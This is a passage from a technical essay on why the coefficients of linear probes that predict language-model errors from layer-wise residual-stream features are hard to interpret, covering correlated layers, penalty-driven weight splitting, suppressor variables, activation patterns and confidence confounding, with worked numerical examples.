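Fifteen of the 16 models had effective depths below the value for uncorrelated updates, mostly because their updates are correlated. Networks with random weights had effective depths of the same order, so much of the correlation comes from the architecture. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that the layers do nothing, since a useful update can leave the state largely unchanged.

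Individual dimensions are also correlated between layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B twice per layer. Typical correlations between a dimension's values in successive recordings were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and they rose with depth. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.95 between adjacent states in some later layers. A high cosine doesn't guarantee a high correlation across questions, because the states may share a large component that is the same for every question. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) found that changes accumulate with distance, so layers far apart differ more than neighbours.

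The trajectory features are probably correlated across layers to different degrees. Cumulative path fraction, direction to final and cumulative coherence build on earlier layers, so their values at layer 20 are close to those at layer 19. Relative update magnitude and the consecutive cosine describe single steps, so they can vary more from one layer to the next.

### How penalties divide the weight

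The earlier example of a layer that copies another showed that the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. The penalty then decides how to split it. Suppose the sum has to be 2:

| Split | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 and −1 | 4 | 10 |

When two inputs are identical, the L2 penalty is smallest if their combined weight is split evenly between them. The L1 penalty is the same for every split in which both coefficients have the same sign, so the fitting software may return any of them. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove both results in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They also prove that an elastic net gives identical inputs identical coefficients, however small its L2 penalty.

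Inputs that are only similar get similar coefficients, which Zou and Hastie call the grouping effect. For linear regression with standardised inputs, they show that the difference between two coefficients of the same sign is at most a constant times

√(2 × (1 − correlation)) / (strength of the L2 part)

*On grouping effect of elastic net* (Zhou, 2013) showed that the elastic net's limit on the difference between two coefficients also holds when they have opposite signs. The limit is proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. This square root is 1 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.32 when ρ is 0.95. But the limit grows as the L2 penalty gets weaker, so an elastic net that is nearly all L1 can still give highly correlated features very different coefficients.

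Eusebi and colleagues tried 54 mixed penalties, and the strength of the L2 part varies by a factor of 180,000 across them. How evenly a probe spreads its weight over neighbouring layers therefore depends heavily on which penalty happened to do best on the validation questions.

### Two resamples, two different layers

Take one input from layer 12 and one from layer 13, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.95. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the probe be a linear regression on a standardised target. If the inputs' correlations with the target are a for layer 12 and b for layer 13, then

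coefficient for layer 12 = (a − 0.95b) / (1 − 0.95²)

and swapping a and b gives the coefficient for layer 13.

Suppose that in one resample of the questions, a is 0.395 and b is 0.385. The coefficients are then 0.30 for layer 12 and 0.10 for layer 13. In a second resample, a is 0.385 and b is 0.395, so the coefficients become 0.10 for layer 12 and 0.30 for layer 13. Each correlation changed by only 0.01, but layer 12's share of the coefficient mass fell from 75% to 25%.

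The two probes' predictions correlate at 0.99. If the true coefficients are both 0.2, either probe's predictions correlate with the target at 0.394, compared with 0.395 for the best possible probe. Testing the probes on new questions would therefore not reveal any error in the coefficients.

Swings of this size are ordinary. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.03 for the sum of the two coefficients but 0.18 for their difference. With 8,000 questions, the number Eusebi and colleagues use for each final fit, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.07, but it rises to 0.15 if the correlation between the inputs is 0.99. A real probe also has hundreds of other inputs that may overlap with these two.

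Adding a penalty changes the split. In this table, every penalty is strong enough to reduce the total weight from 0.40 to 0.20:

| L1's share of the penalty | Coefficients in the first resample, layers 12 / 13 | Layer 12's share, first / second resample |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.300 / 0.100 | 75% / 25% |
| 0% (pure L2) | 0.102 / 0.098 | 51% / 49% |
| 10% | 0.105 / 0.095 | 53% / 47% |
| 50% | 0.122 / 0.078 | 61% / 39% |
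| 95% | 0.183 / 0.017 | 92% / 8% |
| 100% (pure L1) | 0.200 / 0 | 100% / 0% |

The grouping effect is strong when L1 makes up 10% of the penalty and almost gone at 95%. Eusebi and colleagues tried both values, among others. (These percentages are for a penalty whose squared part is halved, as in many software packages.)

The stable split in the L2 rows can still be wrong, even though it looks much more trustworthy. Suppose only layer 12 matters, with a true coefficient of 0.4. The two layers' correlations with the target are then 0.40 and 0.38, and the pure L2 fit gives them coefficients of 0.105 and 0.095. Coefficients that vary smoothly across several layers may therefore come from a signal that enters at just one of them.

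### Eleven features, four measurements

Some features overlap exactly, such as curvature with the consecutive cosine, and signed final support with update to final. Contradictory support and orthogonal mass fraction are also functions of update to final. If c is the cosine between an update and the endpoint, contradictory support is max(0, −c) and orthogonal mass fraction is √(1 − c²). Four of the five endpoint features therefore measure the same angle.

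A coefficient is supposed to give the effect of one input with the others held fixed, but c can't change while √(1 − c²) stays fixed, except by reversing sign. How closely the two are correlated depends on the range of c. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the orthogonal fraction falls almost in a straight line from 0.87 to 0.71, so a positive coefficient on it has nearly the same effect on the prediction as a negative one on update to final. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the orthogonal fraction stays above 0.99 and hardly varies.

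Eusebi and colleagues, for example, describe the CosmosQA errors as drifting sideways in the middle of the network. If most updates at that depth point partly towards the endpoint, "errors drift sideways" and "errors make less progress towards the endpoint" describe the same finding.

Relative update magnitude and cumulative path fraction overlap across layers. Write Rₖ for the relative update magnitude at layer k and Fₖ for the path fraction covered by then, with F₀ = 0. The update at layer k adds ‖mₖ‖/T to the path fraction, and the average update length μ is T/L, so

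Rₖ = ‖mₖ‖/μ = L × (Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁)

Two of the remaining features follow from the others as well. Cumulative coherence times path fraction is ‖sₖ‖/T, the length of the running state relative to the whole path. Call it Dₖ. The law of cosines gives

Dₖ² = Dₖ₋₁² + (Rₖ/L)² + 2 × Dₖ₋₁ × (Rₖ/L) × (update-state alignment at layer k)

so the alignment follows from coherence and path fraction at two neighbouring layers. Projecting every update onto the endpoint gives

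Dₖ × (direction to final at layer k) = sum over layers j up to k of (Rⱼ/L) × (update to final at layer j)

The values of path fraction, consecutive cosine, cumulative coherence and update to final at every layer determine the other seven features, so the eleven features contain at most four separate measurements per layer.

A linear probe can still gain from the extra features, because it can't compute products, square roots or maxima. But curvature and relative update magnitude are linear functions of other inputs, so they give the probe nothing new. With their interaction columns, they make up 128 of the 640 inputs for a 32-layer model with ten features per layer. Without a penalty, the data would not determine these coefficients.

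Duplicates can also increase a family's weight. Eusebi and colleagues note that the "L1 probe is invariant" to the duplicate endpoint feature, which is true of a pure L1 probe's predictions. But splitting a weight equally between two copies halves the L2 penalty, so a duplicated measurement usually gets more total weight than it would alone. The consecutive cosine has this advantage in all 54 mixed settings because curvature duplicates it.

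### Whether the signal is in late update size

On HaluSum, the Qwen2.5-14B probe has positive late-layer coefficients on both relative update magnitude and cumulative path fraction. These have opposing effects, because a high path fraction near the output means the remaining updates must be small.

An eight-layer model shows how far this can go. Suppose a probe has a coefficient of 0.5 on relative update magnitude at layers 7 and 8, a coefficient of 4 on path fraction at layers 6 and 7, and no others. All four coefficients are positive, and all are at a relative depth of 0.75 or more. The path fractions are

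F₆ = 1 − (R₇ + R₈)/8 and F₇ = 1 − R₈/8

Substituting them into the probe gives

0.5R₇ + 0.5R₈ + 4F₆ + 4F₇ = 8 − 0.5R₈

The layer 7 terms cancel, and the final update has a coefficient of −0.5. A larger final update therefore lowers the estimated risk, the opposite of what the coefficients on update size suggest. The two versions make identical predictions, but the coefficient mass falls from 9 to 0.5.

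A coefficient on path fraction at any layer k reduces the effective coefficient on every later update by 1/L of its size, relative to the updates up to layer k. Whether large late updates raise the estimated risk on HaluSum therefore depends on the sizes of the coefficients at each layer, which the published map doesn't show. Rewriting the path-fraction coefficients in terms of Rₖ before drawing the map would show whether they do so through the direct effects. Rewriting the interactions the same way would extend the answer to every level of confidence.

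### Different inputs, similar scores

The Bayesian Linear Lens of Dakhmouche and colleagues shows that the predictions may depend little on the choice of inputs. It ranks candidate features by the F-value from an analysis of variance and keeps the top 100. The F-value compares the difference between a feature's averages for correct and wrong answers with its spread within each group. An elastic net in which L1 makes up 50%, 70% or 90% of the penalty then divides the weight among these features.

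The F-value is calculated for each feature separately, so it ignores overlap between features. If one strong signal appears in similar form at ten layers, all ten copies can be among the 100 selected features, leaving less room for weaker signals that contain new information. Whether a copy near the cutoff is selected may depend on which questions are in the training set. The choice of layers is therefore unstable at two stages, first in the filter and then in the elastic net.

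Dakhmouche and colleagues compared the error scores from four kinds of input for Llama-3.1-8B: raw activations, the simple version that ignores the previous layer, and two kinds of regression from one layer to the next. The scores correlated with each other at 0.96 to 0.98. But a coefficient on a raw activation means something different from a coefficient on how surprising a change between layers is, so four probes that rank the answers almost identically could support four different explanations of the errors.

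Some of this agreement reflects the model's confidence, because each score also correlates at 0.91 to 0.93 with MSP. Controlling for MSP lowers the correlations between the four scores to between 0.76 and 0.89, as calculated from the published values. The designs therefore share much of the information they add to MSP, but they aren't interchangeable.

### Intervals for the shares

A bootstrap shows how much a family share or depth share varies with the sample of questions. Each repetition draws as many questions as there are in the original set, with replacement, then refits the probe and recalculates the share. After a few hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the shares form an interval. Each repetition should choose the penalty again, since the penalty affects the shares. Researchers should also separate training from validation questions before drawing, or copies of the same question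 will end up in both.

In the two-layer example, fitting the probe without a penalty on 1,000 questions would give layer 12 anywhere from about 5% to 95% of the pair's weight, while the total weight of the two layers would be between 0.34 and 0.46. A reader could then make a claim about the pair, but could conclude little about either layer alone.

The interval covers only the variation that comes from the sample of questions, not the effects of the choice of units, the coding of MSP or the duplicate features, which are the same in every refit. It can also be narrow when the coefficient is misleading. A probe with a strong L2 penalty would give layer 12 about half of the weight in every resample, even if the signal came from that layer alone.

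### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, fit a model with an L1 penalty to each of about 100 random halves of the data. They count an input as stable if its coefficient is nonzero in a large enough fraction of the fits. They found that thresholds for this fraction between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give very similar results.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled all but six of the genes across samples, so only those six could still be related to the target, vitamin production. An ordinary L1 fit with a penalty chosen by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. In a plot of selection frequencies, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly, and all six did when they also varied the penalty on each gene at random.

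The method comes with a limit on the expected number of false selections:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

where p is the number of inputs, q the average number selected per fit and π the threshold. For a probe with 640 inputs and a threshold of 0.9, fits that select 22 inputs on average would produce at most one false selection in expectation. The proof assumes that all inputs without a true effect are equally likely to be selected. Correlated layers violate this assumption, because a near-copy of a useful input is much more likely to be selected than an unrelated one.

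Correlated inputs also cause stability selection to miss real signals, because the selections are divided among them. If an L1 fit picks one of four similar layers at random, each layer is selected in about 25% of the fits, and none reaches the selection threshold. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this result for two noisy copies of a hidden variable. They also simulated ten copies, each correlated 0.9 with the hidden variable, alongside ten weaker inputs and 80 irrelevant ones. The copies were selected less often than many of the weaker inputs, although any one copy would have predicted the target better.

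Their solution is to count how often a fit selects at least one member of a cluster. For an error probe, a cluster could be one feature at all layers within a depth bin. In the four-layer example, every fit would select the bin.

Counting a bin as selected whenever at least one of its inputs is selected favors large bins. If a bin contains 40 irrelevant inputs and each has an independent 2% chance of selection, at least one is selected in 55% of fits. Bins should have the same number of inputs, or researchers should compare their selection frequencies with those from fits to shuffled labels. Selection frequency also doesn't measure the size or sign of the coefficient, and it is useless for a pure L2 probe, which gives nearly every input some weight.

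### Merging layers and dropping duplicates

Averaging each feature over the layers of a depth bin before fitting removes most of the overlap within the bin. Adding up absolute coefficients after the fit can instead make the problem worse. If noise turns the coefficients 0.2 and 0.2 into 0.5 and −0.1, their sum is still 0.4, but the sum of their absolute values rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

Averaging neighbouring layers removes any signal that lies in the difference between them. Comparing the AURC of the merged probe with that of the full probe would show this loss. Layers on either side of a bin boundary are still correlated, so a result that holds for only one placement of the boundaries is suspect.

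Dropping exact duplicates is simpler and loses no information. A probe needs only one of consecutive cosine and curvature, one of update to final and signed final support, and one of relative update magnitude and path fraction. The last choice affects the interpretation most. Each update magnitude describes a single layer, so its coefficient is easier to link to a particular depth. But if the signal depends on the length of the path up to some point, a penalised probe may predict less well with update magnitudes, because it needs many small coefficients instead of one on path fraction.

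The nonlinear versions of update to final are harder to drop because they let the probe treat support and opposition differently. A plot of their combined effect against c would show how the probe uses the angle, regardless of how the fit divides the weight among them.

### Overlap between refits

Any comparison between datasets also needs the overlap between refits on the same dataset as a baseline. If an L1 penalty picks one of ten nearly identical features at random, two refits pick the same one only 10% of the time.

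For the HaluSum and CosmosQA maps, one could split each dataset's 8,000 training and validation questions in half and fit a probe to each half. The halves should not share questions, because shared questions make the fits look more repeatable than they are. If the two HaluSum maps resemble each other much more than they resemble the CosmosQA maps, the datasets produce different coefficients. Each probe would have only 4,000 questions, so its map would be noisier than the published ones, but this would affect all four maps equally.

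## Why a feature without signal can get a large weight

A coefficient can be large and the same in every refit even if its input has no relation to error. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this for brain research, where scientists train linear classifiers on many measurement channels at once, such as electrodes on the scalp. Their paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, shows that a classifier can give a large weight to a channel with no signal and a small weight to one with a strong signal. Large weights therefore don't reliably identify the channels that respond to the task, though scientists often assume they do.

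Their simplest example has two channels. One picks up the signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. They are equal in magnitude, although x₂ contains no signal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls an input like x₂ a suppressor, citing a 1974 paper for the term.

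The sign of a suppressor's weight depends only on how the noise enters the other inputs. In an example from *Shared and unique brain network features*, one input is the target minus head motion and the other is head motion. The best weights are both 1, so a reader might conclude that both inputs rise with the target.

x₂ helps the prediction, so its weight isn't a fault in the fit. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes x₂ as independent of the target but informative about it once x₁ is known. For example, if x₁ is 3, the signal is 0 when x₂ is 3, and 3 when x₂ is 0.

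### A suppressor with twice the weight

A suppressor can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two equally common classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only x₁ differs between them. Within each class, both inputs follow a bell curve with this covariance matrix:

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The negative covariance means that x₂ tends to be high when noise pushes x₁ down. Adding some of x₂ to x₁ therefore cancels part of the noise. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the best possible classifier for data of this kind, finds the right amount by multiplying the inverse of Σ by the difference between the class means. The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

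w = Σ⁻¹(3, 0) = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 = (7.1, 14.3)

which is proportional to (1, 2).

| Score | Distance between class means | Variance within a class | Correlation with the label | Wrongly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 6.9% |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 50% |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 3 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.0% |

(The correlations are from the paper's simulated sample, which is why the one for x₂ isn't exactly zero. The other columns follow from the means and covariances.)

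The factor of two depends on the units, since x₂ varies much less than x₁. With standardised inputs the weights are 12.9 and 5.5. But x₂ still gets 30% of the coefficient mass, so standardising doesn't solve the problem.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues call a classifier's weights a filter. A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise. Each weight is a compromise between the two, so the weight alone doesn't show which purpose it serves. An activation pattern describes how strongly the extracted signal shows up in each input.

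To get from one to the other, subtract the mean from every input and let ŝ = Wᵀx be the scores that the weights W produce. Then describe the inputs in terms of the scores:

x = Aŝ + ε

Here A holds the patterns, and ε is whatever part of the inputs is uncorrelated with the scores. Multiplying both sides by ŝᵀ and averaging over the data removes ε, which leaves

Cov(x, ŝ) = A Σŝ

where Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the scores. Since ŝ = Wᵀx, the left side equals Σx W, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Therefore

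A = Σx W Σŝ⁻¹

An error probe has only one score, the log-odds of error, so Σŝ is a single number and the formula becomes

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

One computes it by running the fitted probe on a set of questions, recording the log-odds, and taking the covariance of each input with the log-odds. This requires no refitting.

In the Gaussian example, Σx must include the difference between the classes, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁ and brings it to 3.27. With weights of (1, 2), the covariances with the score are

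x₁: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

x₂: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly shows that only x₁ contains the signal.

If the inputs are standardised and uncorrelated, the weights are proportional to the pattern, so a reader can interpret them directly. But inputs from neighbouring layers are strongly correlated.

### A simulation with a known answer

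Haufe and colleagues then simulated 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The data were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, fitted logistic regressions to them and compared the results with the true pattern of the signal:

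| What they compared with the true pattern | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label, and all patterns | 0.96–0.99 |

All three sets of weights had large values in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. The fits used those channels to subtract the distractor from the upper left. These weights were also highly stable across the 100 datasets, and a significance test would have found them different from zero. A bootstrap or stability selection therefore can't distinguish a suppressor from a feature that carries signal, because the best fit to the data does give the suppressor a nonzero weight.

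The simple correlation with the label did worse than the covariance because it understates the signal when noise is heavy. The signal was as strong in the upper left as in the lower left, but the distractor lowered the correlation in the upper left.

### Why sparsity doesn't help

An L1 penalty can keep an input without signal, because the penalty removes inputs that contribute little to the prediction, and a good suppressor contributes a lot.

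If x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ is the same noise, a linear regression that predicts the signal gives them coefficients of 1 and −1. A growing L1 penalty shrinks both towards zero. Suppose the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 4. By the time the coefficient on x₂ reaches zero, the one on x₁ has fallen to 0.11, and the correlation between the prediction and the signal has dropped from 1 to 0.45. With enough data, cross-validation would never select a penalty this large.

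Sparse weights don't imply a sparse pattern. If four layers contain the same signal, an L1 fit can put all its weight on one of them, although the pattern is equally strong in all four. Conversely, suppose x₁ contains the signal plus three separate disturbances, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ each measure one of the disturbances. The weights are then 1, −1, −1 and −1, but the pattern is 1, 0, 0 and 0. Haufe and colleagues suggest that researchers who expect a signal in only a few places should put the L1 penalty on the pattern. They still recommend penalising the weights when data are scarce, because a better estimate of the signal also gives a better pattern.

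Replacing the coefficients with another popular importance score may not help. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that various widely used attribution methods also give importance to suppressors. In its example, a protected attribute such as gender gets a high score, but the model may be using it only to remove related variation from other inputs, not as a basis for its predictions.

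### Early layers that correct later ones

Suppressors can easily arise in the residual stream because effects of the prompt's topic or wording usually carry over from early layers to later ones. If the error signal first appears in the updates between an early layer and a late one, a probe can read it best by subtracting the early state from the late state to remove these effects. The early layer then gets a large weight even though it contains no error signal.

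Here is an illustration with invented numbers. In a 32-layer model, an input from layer 8 measures only the topic, with a variance of 1 and no relation to error. Between layers 8 and 24 the network adds an error signal to it, which averages 0.5 for wrong answers and −0.5 for correct ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Errors and correct answers are equally common, and all the variation follows bell curves. The log-odds of error are then 4 times the error signal, so the best probe is

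log-odds = 4 × (layer 24) − 4 × (layer 8)

| | Layer 8 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a probe on this layer alone | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Coefficient in the joint probe, standardised inputs | −4.0 | 4.9 |
| Share of the coefficient mass | 45% | 55% |
| Correlation with the joint probe's score | 0 | 0.58 |

The joint probe has an AUROC of 0.92, so layer 8 is very useful. But a coefficient map would show almost half of the total weight a quarter of the way through the network, where the activations carry no information about whether the answer is correct. The mean depth would be 0.53, though the probe takes no input from layers near that depth.

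The sign of a coefficient can also mislead. Suppose the model does slightly worse on some topics, so that the layer 8 input averages 0.1 for errors and −0.1 for correct answers. A probe on layer 8 alone now has a coefficient of 0.2. In the joint probe, the layer 8 coefficient is −3.8, because it still mainly subtracts the topic from layer 24. High values at layer 8 go with errors, but a reader would conclude from the negative coefficient that they go with correct answers. The covariance between the layer 8 input and the probe's score has the correct, positive sign.

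In the earlier regression on layers 12 and 13, whose inputs correlate at 0.95, a coefficient's sign flips easily. If the stronger layer has a correlation of 0.40 with error, the weaker layer's coefficient turns negative when that layer's correlation with error falls below 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38.

Signs can flip even when the inputs overlap less than this. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) found several sign flips in regressions whose two inputs had a variance inflation factor of only 1.10. This standard measure of overlap is 1 for unrelated inputs, and 1.10 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

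In the HaluSum probe of Eusebi and colleagues, early alignment with the endpoint lowers the estimated risk, although they attribute the errors to early commitment. A sign flip of this kind could explain that coefficient, because alignment halfway through the network is probably correlated with several later features in the probe. The covariance of alignment with the probe's log-odds would show whether it has the same sign as the coefficient.

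Layer-by-layer readings of other probes have the same weakness. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) detects hallucinations from attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of the attention. It sums the absolute coefficients of an L1-penalised probe for each layer and suggests that heavier mixing of information in the middle and final layers may drive the hallucination signal. That may be true, but some of those coefficients could belong to features that correct for other features and carry no signal themselves.

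### The reply from brain recordings

Haufe and colleagues chose examples in which the noise is much stronger than the signal. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, tested how often the problem arises in more varied cases. They took recordings from 38 electrodes inside the skull of one epilepsy patient at rest, divided them into trials of two made-up conditions and added an artificial signal to one condition. The noise was therefore real, but they knew which electrodes carried the signal. They varied the number of electrodes with a signal from 2 to 38 and the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the variation of the noise.

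Electrodes without a signal got misleadingly high ranks only when the signal was weak. In most cases they were unlikely to be among the ten electrodes with the largest weights. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, mainly when the signal was strong, so Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda warn against treating the results of such tests as the truth.

They also found that weights matched the signal better after they averaged the absolute weights within each electrode. The cosine similarity rose from 0.66 to 0.84 for a support vector machine (a common linear classifier) and from 0.58 to 0.72 for a sparse method that selects whole electrodes. This is weaker support for adding up coefficients by family or depth than it seems, because absolute weights and added signals are never negative, which guarantees a fairly high cosine. If the added signals were equally strong, a map with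 the same weight on every electrode would average about 0.7 over the 19 signal layouts, only slightly below the sparse method's 0.72.

The reply shows that suppressors needn't dominate every set of weights, but it is less reassuring for error probes. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda didn't vary how the noise was correlated between electrodes, and these correlations create suppressors. They also acknowledge that it's hard to know whether a real dataset resembles their easy cases or their difficult ones. In a language model, the residual stream makes activations strongly correlated between layers, and differences in topic and wording probably outweigh the signs of error in most activations.

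### Differences between class means

A simpler way to get a pattern, without a probe, is to subtract the average input for correct answers from the average input for errors. The weights of LDA or an ordinary least-squares fit are proportional to Σx⁻¹ Cov(x, y), where y is the label. Multiplying by Σx to get the pattern cancels the inverse and leaves Cov(x, y), which with two classes is proportional to the difference between the class means. For logistic regression and penalised probes, the match is only approximate.

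*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduces a "mass-mean" probe, which predicts whether a statement is true from its activations along the difference between the class means. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression tilts away from the direction that represents truth if another varying feature lies at an oblique angle to it. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they also multiply by the inverse covariance matrix, which turns the probe into LDA and restores the noise cancelling.

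To compare the directions, they added each one to a model's activations for false statements and measured how far its answers moved towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression only 0.13, although the two classified about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B the scores were close, at 0.58 and 0.55. A mean difference between likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 in the 13B model, so a strong effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

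Newer models allow a more direct comparison between weights and patterns. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 logistic probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, covering 25 tasks and three late layers of each model. Each probe uses one hidden state from the model's written reasoning to predict whether the model will answer correctly when that state replaces the last hidden state of a prompt that asks only for the answer. This is close to predicting error, though the label describes the result of an intervention.

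| Median cosine similarity | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference between class means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pattern and weights | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Least similar pair among five fits: weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar pair among five fits: patterns | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The inputs to these probes were standardised, so differences in scale during fitting don't explain the gap. But each probe used only one layer, so we can't tell from these figures how far weights and patterns would diverge across layers.

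In other cases, a probe's weights point in nearly the same direction as the difference between class means. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two for logistic regressions on two traits. For compassion, the average cosine was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. Correct and wrong answers usually overlap a great deal, so error probes are likely to resemble the honesty probe in Qwen.

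The weights also depend on the penalty. As an L2 penalty on a logistic regression grows, the weights approach the direction of the difference between the class means, which probably explains why the L2 weights did best in the simulation of Haufe and colleagues. In the two-layer illustration, a very strong L2 penalty would leave layer 8 with almost none of the mass, but the probe would lose most of the benefit of subtracting the topic.

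Lee and colleagues' work on hallucinations gives some evidence of how much a probe gains from cancelling noise. They found that removing a single direction, the shift between the class means, reduced detection to chance. But a classifier that used only this direction did worse than one that used all dimensions, and a version of LDA closed about 73% of the gap between them. LDA differs from the mean difference only by correcting for the covariance of the inputs. Most of the full classifier's advantage therefore seems to come from handling noise better, and many of its weights may reflect the noise more than the hallucinations. The study's data consist of paired examples, so the proportion may differ for a model's ordinary errors.

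### Detecting a feature and finding its direction

The better direction depends on the purpose. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted artificial features, such as timestamps, into medical images and compared activations with and without each feature to find its true direction in an image-recognition network. On all three of their controlled datasets, the difference between class means was closer to the true direction at every convolutional layer, while the weights of a linear classifier separated the two groups of images better. Scaling the inputs brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the difference between means was still closer.

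Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, put the two kinds of direction on one scale. They look for the direction that maximises

(squared correlation with the label) × (variance along the direction)^γ

Setting γ = 0 gives the LDA weights, γ = 1 gives the difference between the class means, and a very large γ gives the direction in which the activations vary most, regardless of the label. Classifiers were trained to recognise birds without relying on the background, with a penalty for using the direction given by each of several values of γ. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 61% to 63% at γ = 0 and highest for γ between about 1 and 2. The LDA direction detects the background very well, but it was thus a poor guide to what the classifier would have used without the penalty.

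### What a pattern can't separate

A pattern shows every input that is correlated with the probe's score. If a model makes more errors on law than on geography, the score will correlate with topic, and every input that differs between law and geography will have a large entry in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues point out that such inputs are at least statistically related to the target, which a suppressor need not be. In the version of the two-layer illustration with harder topics, the positive entry for layer 8 is correct but reflects only which topics are hard.

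Patterns also show where a signal is present, but not where it arose, because the residual stream carries it to later layers. Each duplicate input gets the full value instead of a share of it. This makes patterns much more stable than coefficients, but it also means that summing pattern entries by family or depth counts the same signal many times.

The choice of units also affects patterns. An outlier dimension with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of only 0.05 with the score has a larger covariance with the score than an ordinary dimension with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Standardising the inputs turns the covariances into correlations (times a constant) and reverses the order of the two dimensions. But correlations understate a signal when noise is heavy, as the simulation showed, so comparing both versions is safer than relying on one.

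The pattern can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that measures which take one input at a time have this limitation, although they avoid suppressors. For example, a feature that raises the risk of error for confident answers and lowers it for hesitant ones may have a pattern entry near zero, even though its product with MSP is informative. The pattern for an error probe should therefore include the probe's product columns.

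Those columns are hard to interpret, however, because some of them are nearly copies of MSP. A good error score usually correlates with the model's confidence, so a column that nearly copies MSP will have a large entry in the pattern even if the feature itself is unrelated to error.

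## Separating the error signal from output confidence

A probe can still pick up output confidence when maximum softmax probability (MSP) is not one of its inputs. The model computes its output probabilities from the state after the last layer, so the last few layers contain nearly everything that determines MSP. If confident answers are usually right, a probe can predict errors by reconstructing MSP from those layers. Its coefficients on those layers will then be large because they are close to the output, and a reader may wrongly conclude that errors form late in the network.

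### Partial correlation

A partial correlation shows how strongly two quantities are related apart from what a third quantity explains. Take a probe input, the error label and, as the third quantity, confidence. One linear regression predicts the input from confidence, and its residuals are the part of the input that confidence doesn't predict. A second regression does the same for the error label. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. With a single control z, it follows from the three ordinary correlations:

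partial r(x, y) = (r(x, y) − r(x, z) × r(y, z)) / √((1 − r(x, z)²) × (1 − r(y, z)²))

Suppose z is 1 − MSP, which has a correlation of 0.60 with error. The probe has one input from layer 12 and one from layer 30, and these correlate with each other at 0.19, only because both are related to confidence. The coefficients below come from linear regressions on standardised inputs:

| | Layer 12 | Layer 30 |
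|---|---|---|
| Correlation with error | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with 1 − MSP | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Partial correlation with error | 0.36 | 0 |
| Coefficient without confidence in the probe | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Coefficient with confidence as a separate input | 0.29 | 0 |
| Coefficient after removing confidence from the label only | 0.29 | −0.06 |

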